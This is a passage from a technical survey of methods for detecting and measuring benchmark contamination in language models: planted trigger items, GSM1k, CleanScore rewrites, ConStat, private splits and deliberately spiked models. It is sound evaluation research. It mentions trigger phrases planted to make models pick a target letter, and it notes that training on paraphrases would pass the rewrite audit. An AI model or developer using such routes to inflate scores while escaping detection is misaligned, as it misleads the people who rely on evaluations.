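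An audit of Singh's models with 400 items, each asked once, would almost always have detected the leak in Gemma's SQL items, where the exposed accuracy was 35.67%. It would have detected Mistral's Python leak about nine times in ten. It would have missed Mistral's SQL leak more often than not, because the exposed accuracy there was only 28.05%, even though every answer had appeared in the training data 64 times.

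These figures assume that all the planted items leaked. Shihab and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest leaked share that a test will detect 80% of the time, again with 5% false alarms:

smallest detectable share = 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of items and e is the difference in average score between leaked and clean items, divided by the standard deviation of the clean items' scores. For Gemma on SQL, e is 0.1066/0.433, or about 0.25, so with 400 items at least half would have to leak for the leakage to be reliably detectable. For Mistral on SQL, e is 0.074 and the formula gives 167%, so leakage would not be reliably detectable even if all 400 items leaked. Reliable detection would require about 1,100 items, all of them leaked.

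The formula is only a rough guide. When Shihab and colleagues used it to plan actual tests, it gave the wrong number of items in all nine cases they checked, and they now simulate the test instead. They also argue that a finding of "no evidence" means little unless the auditor reports how large a leak the test could have detected. A score of 30% on 100 planted items does not rule out a leak, since a model that recalled a tenth of the answers would score about 32% on average.

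### From planted items to ordinary questions

Even a clear detection does not measure how much the leak added to the rest of the score. In the DyePack experiments, one pass of fine-tuning on part of MMLU-Pro raised Llama-2's accuracy on that material from 16.1% to 47.5%. When the team put a trigger phrase in a tenth of the questions and fine-tuned the model on this version, its rate of choosing the target letter rose much more, from 9.2% to 97.5%.

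By the rough formula, Llama-2 learned about 97% of the planted answers it would otherwise have missed, but only 37% of the ordinary ones. The planted answers were easier to learn because one rule linking a phrase to a letter covered many questions. An auditor who assumed 97% recall for the ordinary questions would expect a leaked score of at least 97%, even if the clean score were zero. The actual leaked score was 47.5%, so no clean score could fit.

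LeakScale's items could instead underestimate contamination. Each has its own arbitrary answer, so a model can't use reasoning or general knowledge to help remember it. Popular questions also spread through forums, papers and study guides, while nobody has a reason to discuss arbitrary answers. A benchmark's real questions could therefore leak many times while its planted ones leak once or not at all.

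Suppose a model scores 85% on the ordinary questions and 36% on the planted ones, which implies that it recalled about 15% of the planted answers. The auditor cannot determine from the planted items how often the model recalled ordinary answers, and the estimated inflation depends on that rate. If the rate was also 15%, the clean score would be about 82% and the inflation 3 points. If the model recalled half of the ordinary answers, the clean score would be 70% and the inflation 15 points. If it recalled none, there would be no inflation.

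An auditor could narrow that range with ordinary questions that had no chance to leak. *Excess Separability* recommends that benchmark makers set aside a random part of their questions before release and share them only with people who agree not to redistribute them. It notes that this is easy while the makers are building the benchmark but hard afterwards, when someone has to write new questions that match the old ones.

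## CleanScore: comparing public questions with never-published ones

New questions written to match an old benchmark can serve as a blank only if a model that had seen neither set would score the same on both, which is hard to establish.

### New problems for an old test

Scale AI, a company that produces training data, built GSM1k, a version of the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K with entirely new problems (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). People wrote every problem without help from a language model. A writer might see three GSM8K problems that take four steps to solve and then write a new four-step problem. The team requested problems of each length in the same proportions as in GSM8K. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and about a third of the 2,108 drafts failed this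 check because the two answers differed. The team also discarded problems until the remaining answers were about as large as GSM8K's, since models make more mistakes with big numbers. That left 1,205 problems.

The models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept leaked problems out of its largest model alone. They think a strong enough model solves the problems whether or not it has seen them. This fits the rough formula for leakage, in which inflation shrinks as a model's real ability rises.

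If GSM1k were harder than GSM8K, a lower score on it would not indicate contamination, so the team compared their difficulty in several ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing gives 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 from GSM1k. Two models older than GSM8K, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, scored about the same on both sets.

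The older models are the closest thing here to a true blank, because they cannot have seen either set. But they are weak and fail most of the problems in both sets, so their scores are little help in judging which set is harder for a strong model. The timed test is also imprecise, but it suggests that GSM1k is slightly easier, and some Claude models did score higher on it. If GSM1k is easier, the drops understate the effect. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) suggests instead that slight variations between the sets explain part of the drops. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that the two sets, though very similar, are not identically distributed.

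A drop can have causes other than leakage, such as a developer releasing whichever version of a model scores best on GSM8K. To look for leakage, the team measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had a large drop but assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose open training data contain a few GSM8K problems, had almost no drop.

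### Testing the match

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, made the comparison of the two sets a formal requirement. They rewrote the part of TruthfulQA that covers common misconceptions and would not use the new questions until these had passed four tests:

- Models older than TruthfulQA had to score about the same on both sets.
- The questions in each set had to be about equally similar to one another in meaning, as measured with embeddings.
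- A small language model trained to tell old questions from new ones had to do no better than chance.
- People shown two old questions and one new one had to be unable to pick out the new one.

Some of the 20 models tested scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions than on the public ones. The difference was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

Passing these tests means only that they detected no difference, and Currie's warning about "not detected" applies. For one of the older models, the difference in difficulty was −3.3 points with a margin of 8.0, so a real difference of several points could have gone undetected. Such a difference probably could not account for all of GPT-4's 11.1 points, but the possibility makes that figure much less exact than it looks.

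The team could not rebuild the rest of TruthfulQA. Its makers had kept many questions only because a particular version of GPT-3 answered them wrongly, and that version is no longer available. A laboratory has the same problem when it runs out of the original reagent and can no longer run a procedural blank for it.

Haimes and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier study in which models had to fill in a missing answer from TruthfulQA word for word. Of the three models, Mistral 7B succeeded most often (15% of the time) but had the smallest inflation, while GPT-3.5 succeeded least often (10%) and had the largest. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they illustrate that a measure of exposure can be a poor predictor of inflation.

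### One question in three wordings

CleanScore, released in September 2026, avoids much of the problem of matching difficulty by keeping each question and changing only its wording. Opoku and Banahene took 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC, the set of school science questions, and obtained two fresh rewrites of each. For every question they calculated

D = score on the published wording − average score on the two rewrites

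where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If a model gets the published wording and one of the rewrites right, D is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. If it gets all three right or all three wrong, D is 0. The average of D over all the questions is the public-form advantage.

The arithmetic rewrites change the names, objects and sentence structure but keep the numbers and the answer. The science rewrites change only the question and keep the four answer options word for word. A language model drafted the rewrites, and a script checked them. That model came from a different company and family than the audited models. The script let through some arithmetic rewrites that were nearly copies, including one that only changed a discounted bag to a discounted jacket. Near-copies pull D toward zero, but leaving out the 21 affected questions changed no model's result by more than 1.3 points.

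CleanScore measures something narrower than GSM1k does, and a public-form advantage of zero doesn't rule out a large leak. A model that has learned a problem's solution, and not just its wording, can get all three versions right, and its D will then be zero. When Opoku and Banahene contaminated models on purpose, much of the gain carried over to rewrites.

An advantage above zero is also ambiguous, because it includes the ordinary form gap between a question and its rewrites. The control bank for estimating that gap has 100 never-published questions, 60 in arithmetic and 40 in science. Each question has a first wording in the style of the benchmark and two rewrites made under the same rules.

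The average D of these questions is their own form gap, though, and the auditor needs the benchmark's. People wrote GSM8K, while a language model drafted both the first wordings and the rewrites in the control bank. The control bank therefore compares machine-written text with machine-written text, and the audit compares human writing with machine rewriting. Like a chemist's imitation sea water, the control bank may lack something that matters in the real material. The transport radius ρ has to cover any such difference:

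|form gap of the benchmark − form gap of the control bank| ≤ ρ

Opoku and Banahene use a radius of 0.02, or two points, as their main value and also report results for radii from 0 to 0.10. They fixed these values before seeing the results, but they chose 0.02 by judgment.

### From two gaps to one interval

The part of the advantage due to exposure is the public-form advantage minus the benchmark's form gap. Suppose the advantage lies between L and U, and the control bank's form gap between l and u. The interval for the exposure part follows in three steps:

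1. The benchmark's form gap can differ from the control bank's by at most ρ, so it lies between l − ρ and u + ρ.
2. The exposure part is smallest when the advantage is as low as possible and the form gap as high as possible, which gives L − u − ρ.
3. It is largest in the opposite case, which gives U − l + ρ.

For Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, the advantage was 0.018 ± 0.035, so it lies between −0.017 and 0.053. The control bank's form gap was 0.008 ± 0.049, or between −0.041 and 0.057. With a radius of 0.02, the limits are

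lower: −0.017 − 0.057 − 0.02 = −0.094

upper: 0.053 + 0.041 + 0.02 = 0.114

Exposure to the published wording may have added between 0 and 11 points to Phi-3-mini's score, and the best estimate is 1 point.

This interval has only a 90% guarantee, rather than the usual 95%. Each of its two components is a 95% interval, which misses the true value up to 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one misses can be as high as 10%. To restore the 95% guarantee, Opoku and Banahene used 97.5% intervals for both components in the audit itself, which widens Phi-3-mini's interval to about −0.106 to +0.126.

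Adding the two margins also allows for the worst case, in which both errors push the result the same way. A chemist correcting for a blank would add the variances instead, which would reduce the combined margin from 0.084 to √(0.035² + 0.049²), or 0.060. The interval would run from −0.070 to +0.090. Opoku and Banahene plan to do this in a larger audit, but the method relies on a normal approximation that is unsafe for their small control banks. The radius has to be added in full with either method because it represents a possible bias rather than random error.

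If an auditor sets the radius too small, the interval is narrow and often misses the true exposure effect. Opoku and Banahene simulated audits with 800 questions in each bank and a true difference of five points between the form gaps. With a radius of zero, the interval contained the true exposure effect only 44.5% of the time. It contained the effect 93% of the time with a radius of 2.5 points, and nearly always with a radius of five points.

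### An audit of five models

Opoku and Banahene audited five small open models. The table gives the public-form advantage and the control bank's form gap in percentage points, each with its 95% margin.

| Model | GSM8K advantage | GSM8K control | ARC advantage | ARC control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | +1.5 ± 4.5 | +1.7 ± 8.1 | +1.8 ± 4.0 | +1.3 ± 10.2 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +4.5 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 11.9 | +1.5 ± 19.2 | −8.8 ± 11.0 |
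| Phi-3-mini | +1.8 ± 3.5 | +0.8 ± 4.9 | −0.3 ± 19.2 | 0.0 ± 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −2.5 ± 5.5 | +3.3 ± 9.3 | −0.8 ± 2.9 | +2.5 ± 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 ± 4.7 | −1.7 ± 5.2 | +3.3 ± 3.6 | +2.5 ± 8.6 |

Two margins are as large as 19.2 because very few questions had a nonzero D. When fewer than 30 of the 200 do, the normal approximation can fail, so Opoku and Banahene use a bound that assumes only that D lies between −1 and 1. For 200 questions, that bound is √(2 ln 40 / 200), or 0.192, regardless of the data.

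The rule, fixed in advance, was to claim an advantage from exposure only if the intervals for both the advantage and the part of it attributed to exposure excluded zero. No model met the rule on either benchmark. This does not contradict the drops that Scale AI found in the Phi family, since a model can gain from practicing problems like those in GSM8K without depending on their exact wording.

The audit also shows that an error can badly distort a model's scores but barely change the difference between them. The first run cut answers off after 320 tokens, which truncated about 30% of Qwen2.5-7B's arithmetic answers. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the model's score on the published wordings from 71% to 93%, but its advantage on them over the rewritten wordings only moved from −0.5 to −0.8 points. Truncation had lowered both scores about equally, so its effect canceled when one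 was subtracted from the other, much as the blank cancels in exactly matched lead measurements.

Other changes to the procedure did not cancel out. In the first ARC run, each model's answer was the option to which it assigned the highest probability, while in a rerun the models wrote a letter. SmolLM2's form gap on the same 40 control questions went from −8.8 to +8.8 points. Evidently, a control bank can't serve as a blank for a benchmark that is scored differently.

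Opoku and Banahene also compared how confident the models were on published and rewritten questions. Phi-3-mini was more confident on the published ARC questions (p = 0.017) but no more accurate. It may have recognized those questions without its score being inflated, although one p-value this low among ten comparisons may well be due to chance.

### What the audit could have missed

Opoku and Banahene added artificial advantages to their data and simulated thousands of audits to find out how large an advantage the claim rule would detect. The table shows the share of audits that detected an added advantage of ten points.

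| Rule | Audited questions | Control questions | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage alone | 200 | not used | 96% | 100% |
| Full claim rule, as in the audit | 200 | 60 for GSM8K, 40 for ARC | 5% | 11% |
| Full claim rule | 200 | 200 | 13% | 36% |
| Full claim rule | 800 | 200 | 58% | 87% |

The audit as run would usually have missed a 10-point advantage. Even a 20-point advantage would have led to a claim only 58% of the time on GSM8K and 64% on ARC, so the detection limit in Currie's sense is above 20 points. In return, false claims were rare, occurring in at most 0.4% of simulated audits with no added advantage.

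The advantage alone is a far more sensitive measure, but it can't distinguish exposure from clumsy rewriting. Separating the two reduces sensitivity so much because the control banks are small. For Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, the control bank contributes about two thirds of the combined variance, so adding control questions would help much more than adding benchmark questions.

An auditor who treats the control bank's reading as exact risks accusing a model on weak evidence. In SmolLM2's ARC result, the advantage was 1.5 points and the control reading was −8.8, so subtracting the second from the first gives 10.3 points of apparent exposure. Ignoring the control's uncertainty gives an interval of about 5 to 15 points, and under the rule the auditor would have accused the model almost entirely because of how it happened to answer 40 control questions.

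Opoku and Banahene have registered a larger audit, with 800 GSM8K questions and 900 control questions, but have not yet run it. In their simulations, this audit detects a ten-point advantage at least 95% of the time for every model. An earlier plan with 300 control questions would have detected that advantage less than 1% of the time for three of the five models, because too few control questions would have had a nonzero D to avoid the very wide bound.

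Adding questions won't fix a poor match between the control bank and the benchmark, and one result already suggests a poor match. In the rerun with longer answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B had an advantage of −4.0 points on GSM8K and a form gap of +5.8 points on the control bank, a difference of −9.8 points (95% interval −17.7 to −2.0). Having seen a question is unlikely to make a model worse at it, so the two form gaps probably differ by more than the two-point radius allows. Opoku and Banahene decided in advance to report such a result in the larger audit as a failure of the transport assumption, not as evidence about leakage.

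### The placebo check

CleanScore has a second control that needs no assumption about matching. After a model has answered the three versions of a control question, the auditor lets each version in turn play the part of the published one and calculates D. Suppose the model got the first two versions right and the third wrong. The three values of D are then

1 − 0.5 = 0.5, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 0 − 1 = −1

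They add up to zero for any combination of right and wrong answers, so a nonzero total would mean that the program had mixed up the versions or calculated D incorrectly. In the audit, the total was zero for every model on both benchmarks.

Opoku and Banahene conclude that their scoring treats the versions alike, but their check does not establish this. The total is zero for any set of marks, so it would be zero even if the scoring program were more lenient toward one style of wording. The placebo starts after the marking is finished, so it can test only the arithmetic that follows. The shuffled labels in the tumor study may have had the same weakness.

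### Clean models as blanks

Instead of writing questions that no model has seen, an auditor can look for models that have not seen the questions. ConStat, the method of Dekoninck and colleagues, uses a group of 20 reference models together with an imaginary model that guesses at random:

1. All the reference models take the benchmark and a second, similar test. The second test can be a rewording of the benchmark, a set of new questions written by a language model, or another benchmark on the same subject.
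2. The auditor fits a curve that predicts a model's benchmark score from its score on the second test.
3. The suspect model takes both tests, and the auditor subtracts the predicted benchmark score from the actual one.

In an illustration from the paper, a model gets 60% on the second test. The curve predicts 37% on the benchmark, which is harder, but the model gets 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. ConStat doesn't need two equally hard tests, as GSM1k does. Its curve also allows the difference between the tests to depend on how good the model is, which a fixed subtraction doesn't.

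The curve still has to come from clean models. When Dekoninck and colleagues tested each reference model against the others, they found signs of contamination in several. Mistral 7B scored about 8 points too high on GSM8K, and Llama-3-70B scored about 8 points too high on ARC. They removed Mistral 7B from the group. They thought Llama-3-70B was very likely contaminated but kept it because removing more models could have led to more false accusations. Keeping contaminated reference models makes the test less sensitive. If leakage had raised all the reference models' scores by 5 points, a model with 8 points of inflation would appear to have 3.

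The Mistral 7B result agrees with GSM1k, where the Mistral family also did worse on new problems. Language models wrote ConStat's new questions and people wrote GSM1k's, so a flaw shared by both sets is unlikely to explain the agreement.

The second test also has to use the same procedure as the benchmark. When the second test was MathQA, another set of math problems, Phi-2's score on GSM8K appeared to be inflated by 39 points. Dekoninck and colleagues think the answer format was responsible. GSM8K lets a model write out its working, which Phi-2 was good at, while MathQA required it to choose an option immediately.

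Xiao and Cheng (2026) use a clean model more directly, in a paper that Opoku and Banahene describe as the closest to their own. They measure how much a model's accuracy drops from the original questions to paraphrases, and compare this with the drop for a clean base model. The correction can be very large. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text, clean base models score about 21 points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases. An auditor without a blank would have mistaken that gap for massive leakage. After the correction, models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training split showed a difference of −1.2 points, close to the expected zero.

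This works well for leaks during fine-tuning, because the auditor can use the same model from before the fine-tuning as the blank. It can't detect leaks in pre-training, which affect the base model too. Many of the models Xiao and Cheng studied started from Llama-2-7B, and Dekoninck and colleagues note that Llama-2's developer had reported HellaSwag contamination in connection with the 70-billion-parameter version. If the smaller model's data had the same problem, part of the 21 points might come from leakage after all.

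Even a clean model's scores on single questions are noisy. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) compares two batches of answers to GSM8K questions from the same clean Llama-2 model. When answers were scored as right or wrong, the two batches differed by an average of 0.19 per question. The difference fell to 0.04 when the researchers estimated the chance of a correct answer from 50 attempts at each question. Random differences mostly cancel in an average over hundreds of questions, but an auditor who wants to identify which questions leaked needs repeated attempts at each one.

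### Withholding questions at random

Benchmark makers can avoid most of these difficulties by withholding a random part of their questions before release. Any difference in difficulty between the public and withheld parts is then due to chance, so the auditor can calculate how large it is likely to be and doesn't need a transport radius. Haimes and colleagues suggest that makers do this, compare models' scores on the two parts regularly, and eventually retire the benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of how well benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, also recommends withholding some items.

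Random withholding removes the bias but takes many questions, because the public and private parts contain different ones. If a model would get a share p right without leakage, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is

√(p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m))

for n public and m private questions. With 500 of each and p = 0.6, this is 3.1 points. By Currie's rule the critical level is about 5 points and the detection limit about 10. CleanScore's comparison of wordings had a 95% margin of only 3.5 points for Phi-3-mini with 200 questions, because each question was compared with itself.

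Testing more models does little to reduce this error. They all answer the same questions, so if chance put the easier ones in the public part, every model will do better on it. Models that finished training before the release are more useful, because their gap is the blank reading for that split. An auditor can subtract it from the gaps of later models.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, comes close to this design. Its makers drew 500 questions for a private test, with 29 or 30 from each of 17 areas of law. They drew 498 of the remaining questions in the same way for publication, and made sure that no public item shared a question with a private one. Another 672 are in reserve to replace the private test if it leaks. Because both sets are spread evenly over the areas of law, one can't end up by chance with far more tax law, for instance, than the other.

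*AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on Australian clinical policy with 30 public questions and 112 private ones. In a comparison similar to a blank reading, its 28 models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions. If leakage raised a later model's public score by 3.8 points, its two scores would therefore look equal. The reported interval for the gap, 1.5 to 6.3 points, accounts for the choice of models but not the choice of questions. With so few public questions, a different 30 could easily have reversed the gap.

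Two larger benchmarks with public and private parts produced different results. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests how well models use outside software tools, with 500 tasks in each part. Nearly all models scored higher on the public tasks, by up to 9.6 points. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open-source ones. A gap shared by nearly every model may just mean that the public tasks are easier. The difference between companies is harder to explain that way, although the public tasks could happen to suit some companies' models. *MCP-Atlas* treats the gaps as a reason to investigate further, not as evidence of contamination.

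On *GIM* (2026), whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, 47 model configurations had nearly the same estimated ability on the public and never-published questions. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.97, but this alone is weak evidence, since the correlation would be just as high if leakage raised every model's public result by the same amount. The differences between the estimates are stronger evidence, because most were smaller than their standard errors. That rules out large inflation from publishing the questions, but not inflation smaller than those errors.

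Some benchmarks use a program to generate questions, so their makers can produce new private ones at any time. Srivastava and colleagues (2024) turned existing math problems into programs that draw new numbers for every test. Zhang and colleagues point out that such variants cover only a tiny part of the possible problems, so people still have to write new problems to test whether a model can handle a different kind.

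Random withholding measures only the contamination that came from publishing the benchmark. If the makers took their questions from material that was already public, a model may have learned the answers to both the published and the withheld questions from that material. *Measuring what Matters* therefore advises makers to check whether their sources appear in common training data. If the makers of SWE-bench had withheld a random half of their tasks, the original fixes for that half would still have been on GitHub. A model that had memorized the fixes for both halves would have gained equally on each, and the difference between its two scores would have been close to zero.

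## Models contaminated on purpose: how leakage changes a score

An auditor who finds no gap between published and private questions still needs to know whether a real leak would have produced one. To find out, researchers have spiked models by training them on test questions. They know which questions leaked and how often, and can compare the resulting scores with those of an unspiked model or with scores on questions that did not leak.

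### What a rewrite audit misses

Opoku and Banahene used a spike to test CleanScore itself. They fine-tuned small open models on 1,000 records, which included the published wording of 100 of the audit's 200 GSM8K questions but none of the rewrites. Fine-tuning can damage a model's arithmetic in general, so the other 100 questions served as the control:

effect of the leak = change on leaked questions − change on the other questions

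The table shows the first run of Qwen2.5-1.5B, in percent correct.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions, published wording | 46.0 | 61.0 | +15.0 |
| Other questions, published wording | 49.0 | 40.0 | −9.0 |
| Leaked questions, rewrites | 48.5 | 57.0 | +8.5 |
| Other questions, rewrites | 51.5 | 42.5 | −9.0 |

The leak raised the score by 24 points on the published wording and by 17.5 points on rewrites the model had never seen. CleanScore subtracts the second figure from the first, so it would show an advantage of only 6.5 points.

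The experiment covered four models, each trained four times with different random seeds. These are the average effects in points.

| Model | Published wording | Rewrites | Visible to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +24.3 | +15.4 | +8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +12.5 | +4.0 | +8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +46.0 | +36.1 | +9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | +18.0 | +21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | +25.2 | +19.2 | +6.0 |

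On average, about 76% of the leak's effect carried over to the rewrites, where the audit can't detect it (95% interval 50% to 113%). A share above 100% means that the leak raised scores more on the rewrites than on the leaked wording, as it did in StableLM. An auditor of that model would see slightly lower scores on the published wording and have no reason to suspect a leak.

The table shows that an auditor cannot get the total effect by scaling up the visible part. In three of the models, the visible gap was between 8.5 and 9.9 points, while the total effect ranged from 12.5 to 46. In its first run, OLMo lost 34 points on the questions that had not leaked, so part of its 46-point effect came from the leak preventing losses on the leaked questions.

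The effect of a leak can also spread to questions that were not leaked. In an earlier validation with two even smaller models, Opoku and Banahene leaked half of 120 questions and found that the advantage of the published wording rose across the whole set, not clearly more in the leaked half. They think the models learned the general style of the published questions. Leaking rewrites instead of the originals produced no detectable advantage, so a developer could train on paraphrases and pass the audit.

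### A spike in the wrong form

The same experiment on ARC, the school science benchmark, failed at first. After StableLM was fine-tuned on 100 leaked questions, its accuracy on them fell by 18 points, while its accuracy on the other questions rose by 4. Yet the training loss had dropped from 1.01 to 0.16, which suggested that the model had learned the material well.

The model had learned the wrong thing from the leaked records, which listed the options and ended with a letter, such as "Answer: A." The scoring program checks which option's text the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without ever showing it the list of options. Training on the letters had made the model favor whichever option came first, and it chose that option on 68% of the leaked questions. A chemist can make a similar mistake by adding a spike in a chemical form that the method doesn't recover.

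Opoku and Banahene required in advance that the leak raise accuracy by at least 5 points before they would interpret anything else. Without that rule, they might have reported that leaks on ARC do not carry over to rewrites. Their plan also ruled out more ARC studies, but they ran another because the fault was in the leaked records, and they report both studies.

This time the records contained the text of the correct option. The leak raised the score by 49 points on the published wording and 51 on CleanScore's rewrites, so the audit would have measured a gap of −2 points. The rewrites keep the answer options word for word, so a model that has memorized the correct option will pick it in either version.

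When the researchers reworded the options as well, the leak still raised the score by about 20 points (18 to 24 over four training seeds). No person had checked those rewordings, so some may be faulty. The team also ran what amounts to a procedural blank, the same fine-tuning without leaked questions. Its calculated effect was at most 2 points in either direction, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the gains.

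### How many copies it takes

To measure the effect of dose, researchers have to train models from scratch on different numbers of copies of the benchmark questions. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides pairs of models for this purpose, with 1 or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text plus benchmark questions and other passages, each inserted between 0 and 256 times.

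*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) used the larger pair of models almost exactly as a chemist would use a spiked sample and a blank. On questions with no inserted copies, where leakage could not have caused any difference, the comparison between the two models gave −2.2 points. The paper subtracted this value from the results for each of the other doses. The corrected inflation rose at each step from 1 to 4, 16, 64 and 256 copies. If the order of the five results were random, they would rise at every step only 1 time in 120, or less than 1% of the time.

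In the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single leaked copy was enough to raise accuracy on three tests in which the model picks an option or gives a short answer. It takes more copies to raise scores on tests that require a long written solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near the baseline up to about ten copies, then jumped at around 100.

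The loss was far more sensitive to leakage than the score. Schaeffer and colleagues used the clean models to estimate the lowest loss that unlimited computing power could reach on these problems without a leak. Almost all the models trained with just one copy of the test set got below that estimate. A detector that uses the loss could therefore find strong evidence of exposure in a model whose score had hardly changed.

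A long solution is harder to recite because the model has to get every token right. If q₁ is the chance that it produces the first memorized token, q₂ the chance for the second, and so on, then

chance of reciting T tokens = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

With a chance of 99% for every token, the model recites a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In practice it becomes more certain as it goes along, because it has more of the memorized text to continue from. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token t usually follows

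loss = E + A × t^(−α)

where E, A and α depend on the model and the dose. If E is clearly above zero, the chance of finishing falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero, the outcome depends on α. Up to α = 1, the chance still falls toward zero, but more slowly. Above 1, the losses shrink so fast that their sum stays finite, and the model can recite a solution of any length with a fixed chance of success.

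Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes the model's choices more random, cut the scores of lightly contaminated models roughly in half and those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. For the largest model, with 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on short solutions and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. An evaluator could use such a drop as a warning sign, but it would be hard to correct a score with it because a higher temperature also lowers the scores of models that have memorized very little.

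### Do the gains survive rewording?

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the gain from leaked questions survives a change of wording. In Schaeffer and colleagues' models, the gains vanished when the problems had new wording but the same numbers. The Hubble project trained some models on paraphrases of MMLU questions, and those models could not answer the original questions. But CleanScore's spiked models kept about three quarters of the gain. Chai and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on leaked MMLU questions, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 88% even when the leak and the test differed in wording.

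One possible explanation is the stage of training. The gains carried over to reworded questions when researchers fine-tuned a finished model on a concentrated set of questions, but disappeared when the questions were scattered through pre-training. The model's ability may matter too. Schaeffer's clean models solved almost none of the MATH problems, so they may have been able to connect a memorized solution only to its exact wording. No experiment here varied one of these factors while holding the other fixed. If the training stage is the cause, rewrite audits will be better at finding leaks from web text than from fine-tuning.

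### Leaks that wash out

A leak can stop affecting a model's score if the model then trains on enough other text. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measuring training in units of 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla after an earlier model. Between the first and second units, they trained a model with 124 million parameters on benchmark questions repeated up to 144 times. After one more unit, the model still scored higher on the leaked questions. After five more, it had no measurable advantage, even on questions that had appeared 144 times.

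The new text has to be new throughout, because when the team repeated the same 100 million tokens, the leak's effect on the loss leveled off above zero. Questions whose copies were spread evenly over training had the largest effect.

Bordt and colleagues then tried a larger model, OLMo-7B. They added four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained version, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, the gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points.

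They explain part of the forgetting by weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. What remains of an early update after many steps is the product of all the later shrinkages:

share remaining = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × …

Here λ is the strength of the decay and γ is the learning rate at each step. If γ is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the update, and about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In the team's experiments, models forgot leaked questions faster than this formula predicts. The team applied the formula to published training settings and estimated that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data and OLMo-7B the first 40%.

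Hubble supports the same conclusion. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than one trained on 100 billion. When questions were inserted only in the first quarter of training, the final model showed no sign of having memorized them.

So there is a good case that a few copies of a question, seen early in a very long training run, add little or nothing to the final score. But by the same estimate, a leak in the last 90% of Llama's training might still have an effect. A finding of "no measurable difference" also depends on the detection limit. Bordt and colleagues say that a single copy often adds one or two points, which their experiments could barely distinguish from zero. In *Train Once, Answer All*, the effect of 144 copies lasted through five further units of training.

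Leaks late in training are the bigger worry. In Hubble, models memorized more when all the copies came in the last quarter of training than when they were spread throughout. Fine-tuning comes later still, and the K2-Horizon filter found its highest contamination rate in fine-tuning data. In the reasoning-model experiment by Wang and colleagues, the leak raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by an average of 8.8 points. After reinforcement learning on clean problems, the contaminated model was still 5 points ahead of one that had the same training without the leak. With Llama-3.1-8B, the lead shrank only from 7.4 points to 6.3.

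### Why a fixed subtraction fails

The simplest correction would be to measure the inflation in one spiked model and subtract it from the scores of others. The rough formula for leakage illustrates why this fails:

score = p + L × r × (1 − p)

Let p be the model's score without leakage, L the share of questions that leaked, and r the rate at which the model recalls leaked answers it could not have worked out. If L × r is 0.25, a model with p = 0.6 gains 10 points and one with p = 0.9 gains 2.5, so no single estimate of the gain fits both models.

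Bordt and colleagues published accuracies that can be used to check the formula. Their four models trained for one Chinchilla unit each, with the copies scattered at random. The implied recall in the table is the gain divided by the share of unleaked questions that the model got wrong.

| Parameters | Accuracy on unleaked questions | Gain from 4 copies | Implied recall | Gain from 144 copies | Implied recall |
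|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 5.9 | 10% | 54.2 | 94% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 11.0 | 20% | 50.8 | 92% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 15.6 | 31% | 46.9 | 92% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 15.6 | 32% | 43.3 | 90% |

In this experiment, the formula works well with 144 copies. Every model recalls over 90% of the answers, so the gain shrinks as ability rises, and smaller models gain more. With four copies, larger models gain more because they memorize more from a few exposures. An auditor who doesn't know the number of copies therefore can't tell which model needs the larger correction.

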